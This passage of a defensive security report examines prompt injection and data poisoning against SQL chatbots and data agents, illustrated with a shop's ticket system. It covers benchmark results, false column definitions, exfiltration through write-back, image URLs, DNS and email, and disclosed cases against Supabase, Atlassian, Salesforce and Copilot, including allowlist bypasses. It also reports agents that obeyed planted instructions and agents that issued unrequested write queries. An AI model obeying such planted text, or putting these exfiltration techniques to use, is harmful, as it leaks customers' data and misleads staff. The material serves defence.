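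The shop's chatbot runs only SQL, so code injection doesn't apply to it. Without that technique, the figures are 22% for Sonnet 4.6, 32% for GPT-5.2 and 14% for Gemini 3 Flash. These figures still don't apply directly to a ticket form, because some payloads may sit in column comments, which the shop's customers cannot write.

### Tests on later models

Researchers have tested newer models mainly on documents, web pages and general-purpose tools, so the results are only indirect evidence about SQL agents. They suggest that simple overrides have become much less effective. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested planted text in technical documents that models used to write compliance documents. Override attacks succeeded in 30% of trials with GPT-4o and in none with Claude Sonnet 5. Attacks intended to suppress information succeeded in 5% of trials with Sonnet 5, and its average across all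 attack types was 10.7%, so it resisted some other kinds of planted text less well than overrides.

The wording of a planted instruction can matter more than the general mechanism of the attack. *LongPIBench* (2026) compares several attacks on GPT-4.1 (2025) in a CV-screening task. Without an attack, the model produced the attacker's preferred result 5% of the time. This rose to 19% with a fake completion, 27% with an instruction to ignore the context, and 98% with a text that falsely claimed authority. Testing only the familiar instruction to ignore the context would have greatly understated GPT-4.1's vulnerability.

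An attack's success also depends on how closely its goal resembles the user's task. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) reports tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use simulated tools such as email and banking. When the attacker had a fixed goal unrelated to the user's task, the first attempt succeeded in 0.8% of cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.7% with Claude Opus 5. When the goal was an incorrect result close to the user's task, the rates rose to 13.7% and 3.4% on the first attempt, and to 32.4% and 7.5% within three attempts. Harmful goals close to the task succeeded less often, at 5.7% and 2.8% within three attempts. By analogy, a ticket that gives a false account of customers' complaints may be harder for a shop's chatbot to resist than one that asks it to change an email address.

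For attacks on tools, the researchers counted a success only if the agent hadn't behaved the same way without the attack. Tests of SQL agents need this precaution because the agents sometimes try to change a database when no one is attacking them. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (2026) examined 6,416 runs of text-to-SQL agents on ordinary questions. In the configurations the paper calls ungoverned, agents submitted 166 statements that would create, change or delete something. Sonnet 5 submitted 22 of them, one of which reached the database, and GPT-5.6 submitted none.

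An attack can also make the chatbot less useful even when it fails. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering 19 models, attacks against Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in only 8.4% of cases, but the model's score for completing the user's task fell from 75.0% without attacks to 52.6% with them. An employee might therefore get a poor summary of the tickets even though the model hasn't done what the attacker wanted.

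Most of these low success rates come from fixed texts, which the attacker cannot revise after a failure. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), a ready-made attack succeeded in only two of 80 scenarios, but the researchers concluded from tests with adaptive attackers that prompt injection is not solved. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) measures the effect of adaptation on seven web-browsing agents and 1,024 tasks. The original planted texts succeeded in 0.49% to 4% of tasks, depending on the agent. The researchers then revised each text in response to the agent's behaviour, making up to 64 attempts. The success rate rose to 30.66% for Sonnet 5, 65.23% for GPT-5.5 and at least 78% for the other five agents.

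After adaptation, changing an answer was still much easier than making the agent change something else:

| Agent's model | Changed answer | Changed application state |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 40.57% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.43% | 28.52% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 86.00% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.86% | 83.51% |

The shop's attacker can't see the chatbot's answers, so they can't revise tickets this way on the live system. An attacker who can guess which model the shop uses could build a similar chatbot, test tickets on it and submit only the one that works best. *BrowseSafe++* provides limited evidence that such a ticket would also work on the shop's chatbot. The researchers eventually succeeded against all seven agents on 284 of the tasks, or 27.73%, but they adapted the text to each agent separately. The agents were therefore vulnerable on many of the same tasks, but a ticket developed on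 a copy might still fail on the shop's chatbot if the two have different prompts or tools.

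## Planted facts that produce wrong figures or costly queries

A planted record can also do harm without containing instructions for the chatbot. It may contain a false value, a false statement about what the data mean, or a claim that one source overrides another. If the model treats the record as true, the employee gets a wrong answer even though the chatbot has followed only the employee's and developer's instructions.

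A false value misleads everyone who uses the table. If a partner's feed raises an order from £60 to £6,000, both the chatbot's revenue total and the finance team's monthly report will be wrong. A false definition can mislead only the chatbot, because the chatbot reads the definition and writes a new query to fit it, whereas the monthly report runs a query that somebody wrote in advance.

### A false definition of revenue

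Suppose the shop also sells through an online marketplace, and a nightly job imports the marketplace's orders into the `orders` table along with its column comments. The `total` column holds amounts without tax, and they add up to £60,000. An attacker at the marketplace changes the comment on this column to state that amounts include 20% tax. When an employee asks the chatbot for revenue before tax, the model writes:

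```sql
SELECT SUM(total) / 1.2 AS revenue FROM orders;
```

The chatbot reports revenue of £50,000. Without the planted comment, the model would have left out the division and reported £60,000.

If the chatbot sends column comments to the model with the schema, this attack works on a SQL chain as well as an agent, because the model reads the false definition before it writes its only query. The query is valid SQL, changes no data and uses a column that the employee is allowed to see, so neither a syntax check nor a read-only login would stop it. A second model that checked the query against the same comment would probably approve it.

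A cruder definition, such as one stating that amounts are in thousands, would turn £60,000 into £60 million. A check that revenue falls within a plausible range would catch that error, but a range wide enough for seasonal changes in sales would also accept £50,000. To catch both, the shop can compare the chatbot's answer with a figure that doesn't depend on the comment, such as the total in its accounts or the result of a revenue query that a developer wrote in advance. The comparison would show that the £50,000 answer was £10,000, or about 17%, too low.

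Refunds and late entries cause small legitimate differences, so the shop would have to tolerate a gap of perhaps 1% or 2%, and an attacker could keep the distortion within that gap. The comparison also works only if someone already calculates the figure, but employees often ask a chatbot questions that no existing report covers.

Leaving definitions out of the prompt would prevent this attack but make the chatbot less accurate. *SEED* (2025) found that existing systems did substantially worse on the text-to-SQL benchmark BIRD without its hints about what the data mean. It also found accidental errors in the hints for 105 of the 1,534 questions in BIRD's development set. Correcting them improved the results of CodeS, a text-to-SQL model, on those questions.

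### Why filters miss false statements

A filter for planted instructions looks for text meant to direct the model. The comment about tax only describes a column, and a genuine comment could use the same words.

In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested plain false statements on his own memory system for LLM agents, which stores notes from past conversations and retrieves them later. In one test, the user had 20 Spotify playlists, but a planted exchange gave the number as 15. The system's filter caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections in a separate test but none of the 360 false memories. These made up 1.2% of the stored material and cut the accuracy of the agent's answers from 85% to 30%.

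The attacker in this test knew which questions were coming and planted three false exchanges for each, an advantage that the shop's attacker lacks, but did not try to refine the wording. Karunanidhi argues that a better filter would not solve the problem, because telling a false statement from a true one generally requires knowledge outside the text.

A second detector failed in the same way. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) describes a small model trained to compare retrieved text with the user's question and flag instructions that didn't belong. The model caught 99.4% of attacks in the paper's own test set, but almost none in PoisonedRAG, a benchmark of fluent passages containing false facts.

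A false fact can also have the same effect as an instruction. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) gives the example of a network administration document stating that re-entering credentials at a certain web address is standard procedure. The agent stores this as network policy. In the shop, a customer's ticket could state that the company replaces broken teapots without asking for a photograph. If an employee later asks how the shop handles breakages, the model may repeat the customer's claim as company policy.

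A filter that caught every false statement would still miss attacks that use true ones. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) describes an attack that misled agents with a single truthful sentence suggesting a false conclusion. When the attacker could use the best of ten attempts, it succeeded in an average of 54.9% of cases with proprietary models and 80.0% with open-weight models. By analogy, a true comment that some marketplace orders include tax might lead the shop's chatbot to divide every total by 1.2.

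### When the model can check a claim

A model may accept a false record because it has nothing to check the record against. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 for the colour code of a named item and allowed it to abstain. When a tool result contained the wrong code, the model gave that code in 14 of 24 trials, and in 7 of 24 when Bronder repeated the test four days later.

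Metadata that marked the record as unchecked didn't help. With it, the model gave the wrong code in 15 of 24 trials. When the record was correct, the model gave the right code in only 3 of 12 trials, compared with 11 of 12 without the metadata. In a separate run, the model had access to a reliable checking tool, used it every time, and never gave the false code in 96 trials. That run also used different instructions, so the tool may not account for the whole improvement. All the tests used one artificial task.

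*Poisoned Playbooks* (2026), a study of AI security agents, found that the strongest false claims were the ones the agents found hardest to disprove. The false comment about tax is hard to disprove because the shop's three tables contain no product prices or tax records that would contradict it.

### Misleading attacks on data agents

Wang and colleagues tested four methods of misleading an agent with planted content. The table shows each method's success rate on the two commercial systems, and the last column gives the lowest and highest rates among the four open-source systems.

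| Planted content | Databricks | BigQuery | Open-source systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| False facts in table fields and metadata | 24% | 8% | 0–40% |
| False content in a file that the agent converts into company data | 44% | not tested | 8–76% |
| False rules in a document that contradicts the tables | 80% | 84% | 0–100% |
| A forged policy document that contradicts another | 80% | 88% | 8–68% |

Many false facts planted in fields failed because the agent never read them. In the Databricks results, the agent that had blocked every planted-data hijack still accepted most of the false rules in documents, so resistance to planted commands doesn't protect an agent from planted facts.

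The researchers' 10% limit for a successful attack applies to the relative error between the agent's figure *v* and the attacker's target *v\**:

RE = |*v* − *v\**| / *v\**

In the revenue example the attacker's target is £50,000, so any answer from £45,000 to £55,000 would count as a success for the attacker, and the correct £60,000 would not. The rule works less well for small manipulations. If the target were £57,000, the correct answer would be only 5.3% away and would also count as a success.

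The researchers also applied a stricter threshold, which required the answer to be within 1% of the target. Under it, the success rate for false facts in fields fell from 16% to 8% on DB-GPT and from 40% to 32% on DeepAnalyze. For false rules in documents, it fell from 52% to 44% on DB-GPT and stayed at 100% on DeepAnalyze. Most of the successful attacks on these two systems therefore produced answers close to the attacker's figure.

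Some false rules worked with all four models the researchers tried on DB-GPT. One group of these rules required the agent to cap values at a threshold and presented this as a legitimate statistical choice. An analyst might do the same to limit the effect of unusually large orders, so the resulting query would look like careful work.

### Which source the model believes

The document attacks exploit what Wang and colleagues call *implicit trust bias*. When two sources disagree and the agent has no rule about which takes precedence, the model follows an unstated preference. In their example, a column comment contains an instruction to use revenue as stored, but a planted file contains one to multiply all revenue by 1.5. The agent follows the file and reports an inflated total. A forged policy document works similarly by appearing newer, more complete or more authoritative than the genuine one.

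Models don't always give documents priority over tables. On DB-GPT, false rules in documents succeeded in 52% of tests with DeepSeek-V3.2, but only 12% with Sonnet 4.6, 12% with GPT-5.2 and 8% with Gemini 3 Flash. Sonnet 4.6 was, however, the most vulnerable of the four to forged policies, at 44%. The high rates on Databricks and BigQuery therefore may not apply to other products.

These results also come from uploaded documents rather than database rows, and the shop's customers cannot upload documents to the chatbot. For BigQuery, the researchers supplied the planted documents as plain text to ensure the agent received them, but an agent may never retrieve a planted row. The results for table fields are closer to the shop's situation, although customers could not write to all of those fields.

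The document results suggest that an agent that reads prose contradicting a table may rely on the prose instead. If agents relied on a planted field as often as on a document once they had read it, the 24% on Databricks would mean that its agent read the field in about 30% of tests (0.24/0.80), and BigQuery's agent would have read it in about 10%. A support ticket looks less official than a policy document, so an agent would probably rely on it less often even after reading it.

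In tests outside databases, agents adopted false claims more often when the source appeared authoritative. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested agents that search for evidence and write long reports. A single misleading document containing no instructions raised the share of reports that adopted its false conclusion from 0% to 54.7%. With three documents, the average was 61.0% when they came from high-authority institutions and 46.2% when they came from low-authority ones. For Google's Gemini Deep Research, the corresponding figures were 54% and 8%.

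Agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when they received the misleading material before starting their research, and in 85.5% when they received it just before writing. A SQL chain reads its rows just before it answers, so it has no later step where other evidence could correct a false row.

When asked to check the documents, five models with web search had classified every one as misleading, but three of those models also ran the agents that accepted their claims. Instructing the agents to verify evidence during the research lowered the adoption rate on one system from 60–76% to 37–57%, depending on the model. Web search would be less useful to the shop's chatbot, since no public page shows whether the shop's totals include tax.

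A source's name can influence a model even when the content stays the same. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose among news articles and then swapped the outlets' names (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*). The models' choices shifted with the names, and telling them not to favour any source did little to prevent this. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) found that 12 agent models also favoured certain sources when choosing items such as products or hotels. When an item from a preferred source met one requirement fewer than a rival from a disfavoured source, the models still chose it about two-thirds of the time. A prompt that countered the models' assumptions about sources reduced the preference in this study, so the wording of such prompts may matter.

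An outside user who writes the content of a database record may also be able to write the name of its source. For example, a customer can sign a ticket as the shop's finance department. Developers can tell the model which sources take precedence, but the rule is reliable only if the program, not the writer of the text, labels each source.

### Skewed values and expensive joins

An outside user can also slow the chatbot with values the model never reads. A join combines rows that share a value, called the join key. If a key appears *a* times in one table and *b* times in another, the join produces *a* × *b* rows for that key, so one very common key can account for most of the query's computation.

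Suppose 10,000 customers have each sent the shop two tickets. An employee asks which complaints customers have repeated, and the model writes a query that compares each ticket with every ticket from the same customer. This produces four pairs per customer, or 40,000 in total. An attacker then sends 2,000 tickets from a new account. The table grows by only 10%, but the new account adds 4 million pairs (2,000 × 2,000), so the query has to process about 100 times as many as before. Limiting the number of rows in the result may not help, because the database often has to build the pairs before it can count or sort them.

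Wang and colleagues warn that a few skewed values in a shared join key can make a query use orders of magnitude more resources, and that agents have little information about table sizes or how values are distributed. Their experiments on resource use, however, test requests that the person using the agent types in order to waste resources. A request succeeded if it used more than five times the tokens or running time of an ordinary one. Success rates varied by technique, from 24% to 80% on Databricks and from 0% to 16% on BigQuery. On LAMBDA, an open-source system, one request led the agent to combine every row of a 13.8-million-row table with every row of another table of the same size, and the system stopped responding for 30 minutes.

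Planted tickets, by contrast, raise the cost only when an employee's question happens to need a join on the skewed column.

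## How stolen data gets back to the attacker

A planted ticket can make the shop's chatbot look up every customer's email address, but the addresses then appear on the support employee's screen, which the attacker can't see. To get them, the attacker needs the chatbot, the employee's browser or some other program to send them outside the shop's systems, which security engineers call *exfiltration*. An attacker who only wants to falsify an answer or change a record doesn't need this step.

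### Ways out

In *write-back*, the chatbot stores the stolen data in a record that the attacker can read. Suppose the shop lets customers view their own tickets on its website. The attacker submits a ticket that tells the chatbot to read the `customers` table and add the contents to the ticket, then reloads the page to see them. Because the data leaves through the shop's own website, a firewall that blocks unfamiliar destinations doesn't stop it. Write-back works only if the chatbot's database login can write to a table the attacker can read. If a single SQL statement copies the rows from one table to another, the data never enters the prompt or the answer, where a filter might catch it.

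A web address can also carry data. Many chat pages format the model's answer and automatically load any images in it. An image's address can include extra text, such as a customer's email address, and the browser sends the whole address to the server that hosts the image, where the attacker reads the data in the log. SoylentNews' *SearchLeak exploit shows why the industry's approach to LLM security fails* explains that attackers turned to this method because Microsoft's Copilot and most similar products stop the model from submitting web forms or sending emails. An ordinary link works the same way, except that somebody has to click it.

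An attacker can use an image address to get data out without permission to write to the database, and this can work on a SQL chain. The chain's query returns the planted ticket along with other customers' tickets, and the model can copy text from those customers' tickets into the image address. Only a SQL agent could then fetch the `customers` table.

Blocking the image doesn't always stop the leak. Before a browser contacts a server, it looks up the server's name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names. An attacker who runs the DNS server for a domain receives the lookups for names under it. If the stolen text is part of the name, the attacker gets it from the lookup, even if the browser never requests the image.

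The last channel is a tool that sends messages. If the shop gave its chatbot an email tool, a planted ticket could supply the recipient's address, and the model could put the customer data in the body of the email.

| Way out | What the chatbot needs | What sends the data |
|---|---|---|
| Write-back | permission to write where the attacker can read | a SQL statement or a tool call |
| Image address | a page that loads images from answers | the browser, when it shows the answer |
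| Link | a page with clickable links | the employee's click |
| Email or another tool | a tool whose destination the model can choose | a tool call |

### Willison's three conditions

*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes three conditions that together put an LLM system at risk of this theft: access to private data, exposure to text that may contain malicious instructions, and a way to send data to an attacker. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about LLM security, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

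The conditions are often met only when a user connects several tools. Many users do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting LLM applications to databases and other tools. One MCP server might give the model access to private files, another to public web pages and a third to email. A company that reviewed each server separately could approve all three and miss the danger of using them together.

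A single database connection can meet all three conditions. In the shop, the `customers` table is private, the `tickets` table contains text from strangers, and permission to write to `tickets` provides a way to send the data out. Willison points out that Supabase's MCP server had the same combination, as GitHub's had before it.

Supabase later restated the conditions as a model that interprets natural language, tools it can call on its own, and access to sensitive data. This version leaves out untrusted text. An agent that queries only staff salaries, in a database that outsiders cannot write to, would meet Supabase's conditions but not Willison's.

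Willison argues that the only reliable way to prevent these thefts is to remove one of the conditions, and that the route for sending data out is generally the easiest to remove. He objects to relying on measures that only make an attack less likely, because "99% is a failing grade" in application security. If a filter stops 99% of attacks, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

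Removing the way out protects only against theft, not against false answers or changed records.

### Supabase: a ticket read through a developer's login

In 2025 General Analysis, an AI security company, built and attacked a demonstration help desk on Supabase, which provides PostgreSQL databases for web applications. According to Pomerium, which sells access-control software, a customer could create their own tickets and messages through the public form. A support worker could read and answer tickets but had no access to sensitive tables. A developer used Cursor, a code editor whose built-in AI agent connected to the database through Supabase's MCP server.

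Cursor's connection used a login called `service_role`, which is exempt from row-level security, the database's rules about which rows a login may see or change. The attack went as follows:

1. The attacker submitted a ticket containing instructions for Cursor's agent.
2. The developer asked the agent to list the latest tickets.
3. The agent read the planted ticket and then queried a private table, `integration_tokens`.
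4. The agent inserted the contents of that table as a new message in the ticket.
5. The attacker opened the ticket and read the message.

Pomerium notes that the agent did not violate any database permissions. The attack would have failed at the third step under the support worker's login, but the agent was using the developer's login, which could read and write everything.

An engineer at Supabase wrote on the discussion site Hacker News that the company had already begun, a few weeks earlier, to recommend read-only access in its documentation and to wrap query results in a warning to the model. The engineer said that the published attacks no longer worked after these changes, but that the changes did not solve prompt injection. The engineer also complained that General Analysis had not followed Supabase's procedure for reporting flaws or replied to its messages.

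Two months later, Supabase conceded in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that such guardrails had reduced the risk but not eliminated it. It now advised developers never to connect AI agents to production data (the live data of real customers) and to use test databases or anonymised copies instead. Supabase had first disputed General Analysis's setup, but it recognised that many people who build software by instructing an AI have no separate test database.

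Supabase rejected the claim that MCP bypasses row-level security, arguing that the rules remain in force and that the server in the demonstration ran with higher privileges. This is accurate, but row-level security did not protect the tokens because it did not apply to the login that read them.

Read-only access would have stopped the fourth step. Supabase's documentation recommends it, as Willison notes, but he considers the risk enormous even then. Supabase agrees that planted text can still make a read-only agent reveal personal data in its answer, and from there the data could leave through an image URL or a second tool. A read-only setting may also fail. Datadog Security Labs found that Anthropic's reference MCP server for PostgreSQL, now archived, could be made to run arbitrary SQL even though it was meant to be read-only.

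A user can also stop the attack by rejecting a tool call. Supabase notes that most programs like Cursor ask the user to approve each call, but warns that users tire of approving requests and that part of a request may be off the screen. The company also planned a production mode with tighter limits and access tokens restricted to particular tools and data. A later description of the product, *Supabase MCP lets AI query your projects*, still lists the database tools, including the one that executes SQL, as enabled by default, although a developer can restrict the server to one project.

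### Atlassian: a ticket read with an employee's rights

The Supabase demonstration depended on an unusually powerful login, but Cato Networks, a network security company, showed in June 2025 that an employee's ordinary rights could be enough. Cato targeted Jira Service Management, Atlassian's help desk software, used with the MCP server Atlassian had launched the month before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks*.

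*PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025) describes an attack that returns stolen data through a support ticket. An outsider submits a ticket containing planted instructions, and a support engineer asks an AI model, such as Claude Sonnet, to process it through the MCP server. The model follows the instructions with the engineer's permissions, retrieves internal data that the outsider has no right to see, and writes it into the ticket. The outsider gets the data without ever connecting to the MCP server.

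A support engineer needs to read internal records and reply to customers, so the engineer's normal permissions already include access to private data and a way to send it out. Replacing the shop's service account with each employee's own login would therefore reduce the data at risk but would not prevent this attack.

Waizel and colleagues also describe a hypothetical attack in which the ticket carries no stolen data. An attacker takes over a business partner's email account and submits an enhancement request. When a product manager answers it with an automatic reply, instructions planted in the request make the model add a comment linking to a fake internal page to every open Jira issue. An engineer who follows the link gets malware on their computer, which gives the attacker a route into the company that no longer depends on the model.

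The researchers found many public Jira service portals with a Google search. Outsiders can therefore submit tickets to many companies, but the search doesn't show how many of those companies' employees process them through MCP. The report mentions no patch from Atlassian. Waizel and colleagues present the problem as a general pattern, not as one vendor's flaw. Atlassian warns its customers that AI models are highly susceptible to unexpected instructions and that letting agents act for people through MCP carries inherent risks.

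Cato recommends a rule that either blocks MCP calls that create, add or edit records or raises an alert about them, and it sells a product that enforces such rules. Blocking these calls would close the write-back channel, but it would also prevent the engineer from using the AI to post replies, which is part of the reason to connect it to a help desk.

A developer's agent that reads tickets may expose more than customer data. Snyk Labs (2025) describes a finding by Marina Simakov of Zenity Labs, part of a company that sells security software for AI agents, that text planted in Jira could compromise Cursor. Snyk Labs lists credentials among the sensitive data an attacker could target this way.

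### Salesforce: one form and three ways out

Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature lets a company put a form on a public web page and saves each submission as a sales lead. Between September 2025 and September 2026, researchers separately disclosed three attacks that used a public lead form against Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. Each attack sent the data out by a different route.

In the ForcedLeak attack, Noma Security put instructions in a sales lead's description field. When an employee asked Agentforce, Salesforce's AI agent, an ordinary question about the lead, the agent also followed the instructions, retrieved details of other leads and placed them in an image address. Noma sells a security platform for AI agents (SecurityWeek, *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*).

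Salesforce defended against this with a *content security policy*, a list of the domains from which the browser may load content. But one domain on the list had expired, and Noma bought it for $5, according to The Hacker News (2025), a security news site. The browser then treated Noma's server as trusted by Salesforce.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. Salesforce took back the domain and, in September, began enforcing a list of trusted addresses on its agents' output, which it described as protection if a prompt injection has already succeeded. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that the flaw was first rated 9.1 and later 9.4 on the 10-point CVSS severity scale. The scale measures how much harm a flaw could do and how easily an attacker could exploit it, but doesn't measure how often a planted text works.

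Capsule Security, another AI agent security company, published the second disclosure, PipeLeak, in April 2026. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) describes how text in a public lead form made the agent send customer data by email, which does not depend on the browser loading an image. Capsule found no limit on the amount of data the agent would send, and the employee saw no sign that it had sent any. Salesforce replied that it had fixed "the specific scenario described", according to Claw Times, and made human confirmation the default for agents' email actions.

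Zenity published the third, SalesBleed, on 24 September 2026. Its planted text made an agent look up company names and deal sizes and send them out through DNS. This evaded the trusted-address control Salesforce had introduced after ForcedLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* reports that Zenity notified Salesforce in June and that Salesforce completed its fix on 18 August. Zenity pointed out that the attacker could have requested any data the agent's query tool could reach, including accounts and contacts in a typical installation.

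Salesforce's fixes blocked particular routes for sending data out, but its agents still read what strangers wrote in lead forms. This is consistent with Willison's advice to remove the attacker's means of getting data out, provided that Salesforce finds every route, but three teams in a year each found one it had missed.

### Copilot Studio: from open inbox to public form

In 2025 Zenity built a replica of a customer service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had made with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building AI agents. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) reports that Zenity sent the replica an email with planted instructions, and it replied with customer data from Salesforce. The agent was designed to answer emails, so its replies could carry data to an attacker. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* criticises McKinsey for letting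 any incoming email start its agent. Microsoft fixed the flaw that Zenity reported.

Capsule then found ShareLeak, in which the planted text came through a SharePoint form and the agent emailed the data out. Capsule reported it to Microsoft in November 2025. Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026 and published the official record, MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), a week later. According to STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), the attacker needed no account, the victim didn't have to do anything, and the vulnerability has a severity score of 7.5.

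Accounts of the patch differ. Claw Times, relying on VentureBeat's reporting, claims that the patch did not fully stop data from leaving. STAR Labs lists an official fix. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) records patches from Microsoft and Salesforce but warns that such flaws are hard to mitigate fully.

### Restricting outbound addresses

A list of allowed domains protects data only if every domain on it is safe. ForcedLeak exploited a domain that had changed owners. Two later attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, used one that Microsoft still owned.

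In the SearchLeak attack, which the data security company Varonis disclosed in June 2026, an employee clicked a link containing instructions for Copilot. Copilot searched the employee's emails and put what it found in the address of an image. Copilot's policy blocked images from most websites but allowed requests to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, so Varonis addressed the image request to Bing, which passed it on to the attacker's server.

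Varonis also exploited the timing of a second safeguard. Microsoft wrapped Copilot's finished answers in a marker that made the browser show any image code as plain text. But Copilot sent its answer to the browser piece by piece and added the marker only at the end, after the browser had already requested the image. SearchLeak started from a link rather than a stored record, but an attacker could exploit the same weakness in the page with a planted ticket.

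Cato later reported ReLeak, a set of three ways to steal data with a malicious email that Copilot reads. One again used Bing as a relay. In another, Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing an address, and Microsoft's background systems opened the address while processing the file. The third got past the network restrictions on the isolated environment where Copilot runs Python code. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the employee did not have to open the email or click anything, and Microsoft patched all three.

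The shop can restrict its chatbot much more tightly than Microsoft can restrict Copilot, because the chatbot does less. Employees who ask about complaints don't need images, clickable links or generated files. The page can show every answer as plain text from the first word, and the shop can block the chatbot's server from contacting any outside address except the model provider's. Together with a read-only login and no email tool, these restrictions remove every exit listed in the table.

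An employee can unknowingly send stolen data to the attacker. Suppose the employee asks the model to draft a reply to the attacker's ticket, and text the attacker planted makes the model include another customer's address in a long message. If the employee sends the draft without reading it closely, the attacker receives the address.

### Demonstrations and real attacks

The Supabase, Atlassian, Salesforce and Copilot cases were all demonstrations by security companies, none of which reported a theft from a real customer. Supabase said in September 2025 that there had been no reported incident of a customer losing data through MCP. Microsoft marked ShareLeak as not exploited, and Cato knew of no customers affected by ReLeak. According to STAR Labs, EPSS, a statistical forecast of whether attackers will use a flaw, gives ShareLeak a 1.4% chance of exploitation within 30 days.

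Most of the companies that found these flaws sell protection against them, so they have a reason to make the flaws sound serious. Office 365 for IT Pros says it is instinctively suspicious of such reports because many are overhyped, but it found Zenity's sobering. The fixes from Microsoft and Salesforce are better evidence, because neither company had a commercial reason to confirm flaws that did not exist.

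The lack of known victims is weaker evidence of safety than it may appear. The agent uses a valid login and its normal tools, so the database's log shows permitted queries. In PipeLeak, the employee noticed nothing. To detect an attack, a company would have to compare the agent's actions with the employee's request, and few would have a reason to do so.

Companies already use planted text commercially. Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries that were meant to bias AI assistants' recommendations. These companies wanted to change what the assistant told its user, so they didn't need a way to get data out.

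## Screening stored text and training models to ignore it

Blocking every route out of the system protects customers' data, but the chatbot still reads planted tickets and can still give false answers. The shop can also check a ticket when a customer submits it, mark or inspect it when the chatbot reads it back, and choose a model trained to ignore instructions in data. These measures lower the chance that planted text survives and the chance that the model follows it, which are two of the four factors behind a successful attack.

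### Checks on the form

The most thorough check is to stop collecting prose. If the form offers a list of reasons for complaining, the database can enforce the list:

```sql
ALTER TABLE tickets ADD COLUMN reason text
  CHECK (reason IN ('damaged', 'late', 'wrong item', 'refund', 'other'));
```

The chatbot can then answer a question about complaints by counting the tickets for each reason, and no customer's wording enters the prompt. Enforcing the rule only on the web page would not be enough, because an attacker can send data to the server without using the page. However, the shop loses detail. The chatbot can report that damaged goods are the most common complaint, but not that teapot lids keep cracking. An attacker can still distort the counts by submitting many tickets with the same reason.

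If the shop needs the prose, it can limit the length. A short limit suits a field such as a name and leaves no room for a long imitation of the agent's working format. A length limit protects a ticket body less, because an attack can be shorter than most complaints.

The shop can also screen each new ticket and hold suspicious ones for review. This doesn't have to delay the customer, because support staff can see every ticket immediately. The chatbot's queries skip the held ones until someone reviews them.

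### False alarms

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one ticket in 10,000 is planted, and the filter catches 95% of planted tickets but wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. In 10,000 tickets it will flag, on average, 0.95 planted tickets (0.95 × 1) and about 100 genuine ones (0.01 × 9,999). That is about 105 false alarms for each real detection. The chance that a flagged ticket is planted is therefore

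P(planted | flagged) = 0.95 / (0.95 + 99.99) ≈ 0.9%.

Catching more attacks would barely reduce the number of false alarms per detection, since even a filter that caught every planted ticket would raise about 100 false alarms for each one. To get down to one false alarm per detection, the filter could wrongly flag no more than about 0.01% of genuine tickets.

Whether this is a problem depends on how many tickets arrive. The shop gets 50 a day, so someone has to read one harmless ticket every two days. A large retailer that receives 10,000 a day would have 100 to review daily, nearly all harmless, and its reviewers might start approving them without reading them.

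The proportion of alarms that are real also changes during an attack. If an attacker submits 100 variations among 10,000 tickets, the filter flags about 95 of them and 99 legitimate tickets, so nearly half the alarms are real. Staff who notice several suspicious tickets from one account can then look for the five or so that the filter missed.

### Marking rows as data

When the chatbot reads a ticket back, the program can mark it as data. The simplest way is to put a delimiter, such as a tag, before and after each ticket and tell the model not to follow any instructions between them. If the tag is always the same, an attacker can write the closing tag inside the ticket, so the rest of the ticket seems to come from the developer. Using a new random tag for each question prevents this, because the attacker can't know it in advance.

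The program can also encode the ticket, for example in Base64, which writes text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The planted sentence then no longer resembles the developer's instructions. But the model has to decode the ticket to summarise it. Weak models may make mistakes in decoding, and strong ones can still follow the attacker's sentence once they have recovered it in full.

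Microsoft marks untrusted text with a technique called spotlighting and also uses its Prompt Shields detector, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Marking alone can have a modest effect. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests with marking alone, planted text still spoiled three-quarters of the summaries.

Supabase wraps query results in a warning. It says it tested this warning on less capable models, which are more susceptible to prompt injection, to make sure they wouldn't fall for the attack. It also experimented with LLM classifiers for dangerous content, but the two measures together didn't eliminate the risk.

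Testing on weaker models is sensible, but it can miss attacks that are too complex for those models to carry out in full. PaLM 2 and Llama 2, for example, could not complete the multi-step attack.

### Guard models

A *guard model* inspects the rows before the main model receives them. In the design by Pedro and colleagues, the chatbot runs its query and passes the result to a second LLM, which has no access to the database and decides only whether the rows contain a suspected attack. If it reports one, the program stops.

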